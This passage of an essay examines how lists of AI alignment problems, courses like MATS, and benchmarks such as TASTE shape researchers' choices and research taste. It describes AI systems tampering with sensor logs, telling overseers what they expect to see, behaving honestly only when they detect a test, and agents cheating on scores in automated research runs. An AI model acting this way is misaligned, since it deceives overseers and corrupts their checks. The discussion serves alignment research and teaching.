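None of these figures isolates the effect of reading a list. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were increased skill (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). None of the reported categories was about reading. In the 2024 survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant share of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

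Reading can still matter a great deal to some people. One alumnus in the 2024 survey called MATS the most significant event of their life apart from reading "the sequences", a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Another thought they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations without MATS. They seem to have gone to ARC, which wrote the ELK report, so MATS may have moved them from one hard problem to another.

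A fellow who takes up interpretability may have read Nanda's list, and may also have an interpretability mentor and know which organisations are hiring. Nanda selects fellows himself through a process parallel to MATS's own, so he can influence a newcomer first through his list and then as a mentor.

Training programmes also influence the lists. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which later compiled the 2025 interpretability review, would not exist without the programme. If more people work on interpretability after the review, it may have attracted them, or the same mentors and funding may have supported both the review and the new researchers.

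Short grants also affect what people work on. A junior researcher commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment* had stopped chasing papers six months earlier and was much happier, and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Another commenter, replying to criticism of MATS, wanted some scholars to get one or two years of unconditional funding. Someone on a six-month grant has reason to choose a problem from a research-agenda list even if a difficulty list has completely convinced them.

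Some work shows signs of a particular list's influence, such as the entries in the spreadsheet for Nanda's problems, or DeepMind's sushi-belt test of a fault that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had predicted. These signs are better evidence than a citation, which researchers may add to an introduction after they have chosen the project. But they don't show what the researchers would have done without the list. They might have found the same problem elsewhere, or worked on a different one with the same mentor.

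### Evidence that a list changed someone's priorities

A course could test how the choice of list affects what people work on by randomly assigning half its students to read *AGI Ruin* first and the other half to read *Concrete Problems* first. Everyone would rank the same set of project descriptions before and after reading, and the organisers would check six months later what each person was working on. Ranking the projects twice wouldn't be enough with only one group, because people change their minds during any course.

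The numbers needed are manageable for a large course. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of the two groups that end up on hard problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about

$$\frac{7.84\,\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. If one list leads 30% to hard problems and the other 40%, that is roughly 350 in each group. A single MATS cohort of about 120, split in half, could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 30% to 55%.

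If the two groups' rankings diverged but both groups ended up on the same kinds of project, the lists would have changed people's opinions, while jobs, grants or mentors determined what they worked on. A lasting difference between the groups' projects, among students with similar mentors and funding, would be good evidence that the first list affected what they worked on.

Courses also change their reading for their own reasons, so cohorts can be compared without running an experiment. For its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS replaced its earlier training, Alignment 201, with a new curriculum about the main strategic disagreements in AI safety. But 16 of the 20 mentors were also new, so if that cohort chose different problems than earlier cohorts did, nobody could tell whether the reading or the mentors had caused the change.

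BlueDot Impact's course may offer a better test of whether a curriculum shapes what people work on. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* who had built an alternative said that BlueDot dropped its module on agent foundations. BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals courses were the third-largest source of applicants in one MATS round. Researchers could compare BlueDot's graduates before and after the change with applicants who came by other routes over the same period. Suppose the share interested in theory fell from 40% to 30% among the graduates and from 35% to 32% among the others. The drop would be seven percentage points larger among the graduates, and the missing module would be an obvious possible cause of that difference.

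Any such study would have to follow the people who leave as well as those who stay. After two rounds in the invented example, a survey of working researchers would reach about 24 people like Bob and quite possibly nobody like Alice. The results would suggest that hardly anyone had started on a hard problem, even though half of all the newcomers had.

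## Can a list teach research taste?

A newcomer may choose a first project from a list. A year later the project is finished, the list is out of date, and the newcomer has to choose again, perhaps among problems that nobody has written down.

Readers might learn from a list which problems experienced people value and why. They might also develop research taste, the ability to judge an unfamiliar problem by themselves. Research-agenda lists are good at showing what their writers value, as Nanda's stars do. Difficulty lists consist almost entirely of reasons, and a reader can apply those reasons to a plan the writer never saw. Lists with ratings offer some of both.

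All of these lists leave out the problems their writers considered and rejected. A student who learns from them is a little like a trainee examiner who has read only the best essays, because someone else has already done the judging and the student can't see how.

### Learning from solved problems

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that students learn a science largely by working through standard problems with known answers. With enough practice, they can see that a new problem resembles one they have solved. Researchers in an established field then use its shared methods to choose puzzles they expect to be soluble.

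Kuhn's account of how students learn from solved puzzles is a good argument for research-agenda lists. A student who has worked out how a small network finds the larger of two digits may recognise a similar mechanism in another network. But Kuhn was describing fields that already have shared methods. Alignment researchers don't agree on which problems are soluble, so practice on solved puzzles could leave a student expecting a guarantee that each problem can be solved, which the field can't give.

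The biologist Uri Alon's *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009) compares problems by feasibility and interest, where interest is roughly how much the answer would add to what people know. He suggests that beginners start with feasible problems and take on harder, more interesting ones as they gain experience. He also tells them to spend months choosing. A newcomer who followed his advice would start with Nanda's A problems and turn to Yudkowsky's points much later, although someone who thinks time is short may not want to wait.

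Nanda describes taste as something people train through feedback, and the feedback is slow. A programmer learns about a mistake in minutes, while a researcher may need months to learn that a project was a bad idea. Suppose someone can pick the better of two projects 65% of the time. We would need about 85 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this person from someone who guesses, by the usual statistical standard. That means knowing how 170 projects turned out, and few people finish that many in a career.

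Newcomers therefore have to rely on other people's experience. A mentor can react to an idea in minutes, and a student will learn more from the reaction by predicting it first. The digit exercise also gives quick feedback on whether an explanation is right, but not on whether the question was worth asking.

### Doubts about training

Yudkowsky thinks the important ability is noticing a fatal difficulty before anyone has to persuade you of it. In point 39 he says he doesn't know how to train this ability in others. In point 40 he adds that people who did brilliant work in fields with tight feedback loops may not do as well without them. If he is right, a hundred quick exercises could make someone excellent at such exercises without teaching them to notice fatal difficulties on their own.

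Wentworth has tried training people to see a way into the hard problems. He concludes in *The Field of AI Alignment* that nothing replaces years of technical study, and he puts the necessary level at roughly that of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience. He has only an undergraduate degree but studied a great deal on his own, so by his own account, someone can reach that level by reading. Most of the reading would be mathematics and physics, and a list of alignment problems would be a small part of it.

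One reviewer found much of the post insightful but disagreed with its emphasis on confronting the central problem. The reviewer thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity and taste, if both were developed well enough.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth reports a test of his claim, and Wentworth doesn't describe the training he tried. Their standard is also very high. A course can be worthwhile if its students choose somewhat better projects afterwards, even if none of them could have written *AGI Ruin*. Critch similarly rates some areas much higher as training than as direct help.

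### Exercises that use a list

The simplest exercise is for a student to spend an hour writing down ways a proposal could fail, and only then read a published list. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (point 41) treats the ability to write such a list unprompted as a sign of who belongs in the field, but writing one also works as practice. Students who read the published list first will find it hard to tell which objections they would have found themselves.

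Two students can also estimate how much they both missed. If their lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ objections, with $m$ in common, a rough estimate of the total number is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Biologists use this formula to count fish. They mark some and see how many of those turn up in a second catch. If two students each write down 12 objections and six appear on both lists, the estimate is 24 objections in total. The students have found 18 between them, so about six are missing. The real number is probably higher, because people tend to think of the same obvious objections first.

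A different exercise uses the computer game Baba Is You, in which players change the rules of a puzzle by pushing words around. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels on the first attempt. Participants apparently kept making the same excuse as his imaginary researcher Carol, that a problem was impossible without some simplifying assumption. Players soon find out which assumption was false, whereas in research the habit can go uncorrected for years. The lesson may not carry over to alignment, however.

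The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is built around a game between a builder and a breaker, and one person can play both roles. The builder proposes a way to train an AI. The breaker describes a possible scenario where the proposal fails, and the builder then has to revise the proposal.

In an invented proposal, an AI runs a hospital's vaccine freezer. Staff can't check the vaccine directly, so they rely on a temperature log, which the AI could tamper with. The builder wants to train the AI to answer "Is the vaccine still cold?" using 1,000 past cases in which staff recorded an answer.

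The breaker looks for a bad model that would do just as well in training. An honest model reports whether the vaccine is cold, while a bad one reports what staff would conclude from the log. If the log was right in all 1,000 cases, both models score 100% and the data give no reason to prefer the honest one. If the log was wrong in ten cases and staff believed it, the honest model scores 99% and the bad one still scores 100%, so training would favour the bad one.

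The builder responds by staging failures. Staff secretly let a few boxes get warm, fake the log and record the true answer. A model that only repeats the log now gets these cases wrong. But the breaker can imagine another bad model, which reports what people would conclude from the log together with any traces the staged failures left. This model will give the wrong answer if the AI tampers with the log in a way staff never thought of.

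So the builder proposes training the model on three kinds of tampering and testing it on a fourth. This doesn't answer the breaker's objection, because people thought of the fourth kind too. But the experiment gives a measurable result, and a student could get one within days by running a small version with simulated freezers.

The student can now open the lists. Point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, on raters' predictable mistakes, is a general form of the breaker's first objection. The experiment resembles the "delusion box" tests that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. The lists also raise a possibility neither player considered, that the AI might recognise a staged failure and answer honestly only because it is being tested.

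The student still has to exercise some taste in choosing a project. One option is the experiment with the fourth kind of tampering. Another is to find a method that doesn't depend on accurate sensors, which is where Carol gave up. The student should choose one, write down why, and say what result would show that the choice was wrong. A partner should argue for the other.

The breaker in this game needs only a possible failure, however unlikely, so a student can become good at rejecting every proposal. The exercise is more like choosing real projects if the breaker also estimates how likely each failure is and how much the proposal would help if the failure didn't happen.

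### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tried to measure research taste directly, in AI models rather than students. It tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

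The researchers' first impressions were surprisingly inconsistent:

| Judgements compared | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion |
|---|---|
| First impressions of proposals answering the same question | 53% |
| The same, after discussion and with strong confidence | 68% |
| The final set of 92 pairs | 77% |

A coin toss would give 50%, so an experienced researcher's quick, private opinion of such a proposal was almost useless for predicting what another would think.

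The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the 92 final pairs. Someone guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of attempts, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. All the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within that range, the lowest at 41%.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators agreed that models had done worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other, which is a narrower claim than that they had done worse than human researchers in general. The models had no such discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this was too little for a considered opinion.

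Part of the models' poor performance came from judging proposals by the wrong criterion. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

They also had a smaller finding, that giving models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The explanations showed that models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A student can do the same with Nanda's stars or Critch's scores. A student who notices that a respected person likes interpretability can predict that person's next choice fairly well without learning anything about interpretability.

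Discussion may teach research taste better than a list does. Baig and colleagues recorded conversations between researchers and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different results, for instance when a technique was used under new conditions. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Newcomers can learn about earlier work from a good list, but they usually have to talk to a colleague to find out that they disagree about whether a technique will generalise.

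### Agreement and being right

Nobody carried out the proposals in the final pairs to see which was better. The labels show what a confident researcher preferred, and this can differ from what would have reduced the risk from AI.

Suppose the experts' labelled choice is the better project with probability $q$. A judge who always picks the better project would then match the labels with probability $q$. If $q$ were 60%, this perfect judge would score 60%, the same as Fable 5, while a model that copied the experts exactly would score 100% but pick the better project only 60% of the time.

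The agreement among the researchers doesn't settle how often they were right either. If two people are each right with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This is 77% when $q$ is about 87%, which would be impressive. But researchers who trained in the same places and read the same papers may make the same mistakes. They could then agree 77% of the time and be right no more often than chance. All ten researchers came from two organisations and did empirical work. If Wentworth is right that most of the field works on easy problems, a benchmark like this could reward a preference for easy problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that shared errors like these could lead people to believe a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

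*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, another test of taste. It ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations rather than by asking experts, on the theory that the papers cited fastest helped the field most. Citations at least reflect what happened after the research was done. But papers on popular problems have more people to cite them, so the test has a version of the same difficulty.

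Whenever a mentor judges their ideas, students risk learning to predict the mentor's judgments without developing research taste. Predicting those judgments is useful, since the mentor probably knows more than they do, but students develop taste only when they can also say what the mentor might be wrong about.

### When agents can do the exercises

A student who picks a well-defined problem from a research-agenda list may now find that an AI agent can solve it faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), described earlier, compared AI agents with people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose training methods. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30, covering seven of the ten failures, such as deception.

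The agents worked in teams of five. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, wrote a short paper describing a new one, trained a small model for about half an hour and saw the score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. At about \$4 an hour for each agent, the team cost roughly \$130, not counting the computer that trained the models, compared with \$1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

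Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. This seems to compare the agents' best ideas with the average human idea. The humans also had a much harder job, because they never saw a result and couldn't revise anything. The scoring rule gives zero to any method that fails to improve even one of its benchmarks, which is an easy mistake to fix if you know about it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

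Luck also inflates the agents' figure, because it is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of about three points, the highest would look about eight points better than it was. Eight points is far too little to explain the gap on deception. Chen and colleagues think the result shows that agents can try promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and they don't treat it as a direct contest.

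Another experiment tested whether human taste helped the agents. Thirty runs began with a researcher's idea and 30 let the agents choose their own, with similar results. In a separate test on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), removing the survey of earlier methods lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was a single run, so the drop may not mean much. Still, these agents seem to have gained more from a good list of methods than from an expert's suggestion about where to start.

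The agents' own taste was fairly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from a well-known paper. People also chose the ten failures for them and built or selected the benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and calls the failures "well-characterized", which makes the claim narrower and more accurate. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models, so agents have no score to improve.

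In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents could outperform people on one open alignment problem, which is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Agents have done less well on ordinary work with less definite goals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

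### What a course should teach now

Well-defined problems are still useful as practice. Students who work out how a network compares two digits learn what it is like to believe a wrong explanation. Most did the exercise for that reason even before agents could do it, because nobody needed another explanation then either. Students may need that experience more now. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often came away with wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated, and the scores they were improving often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. A student who has never run an experiment is unlikely to notice either problem.

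Such problems make less useful first publications. If a team of agents can beat a newcomer's method for \$130, the newcomer should probably work on the benchmark instead. They could look for a failure the benchmark misses, or build a benchmark for a failure that has none. This work is closer to choosing a problem, and Chen and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for it.

Agents could help people practise judgement. Each agent had to finish its short paper before seeing a result. A teacher with access to those papers could show students two at a time, ask which method scored higher, and immediately reveal the answer. A student could make 85 comparisons in a few days, enough to tell whether they were doing better than chance.

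Predicting benchmark scores would train students to judge methods against a score someone else had chosen. *TASTE* distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that isn't, and says nobody knows how well the first carries over to the second. Yudkowsky's point 40 raises the same doubt about people. A teacher could test this by giving the same students older proposals that had no benchmarks and having them argue for their choices before learning what became of each project. The teacher could then see whether the students who were best at predicting scores also made better choices among these proposals. The teacher would have to decide what counts as a better choice, which would be harder than reading a score.
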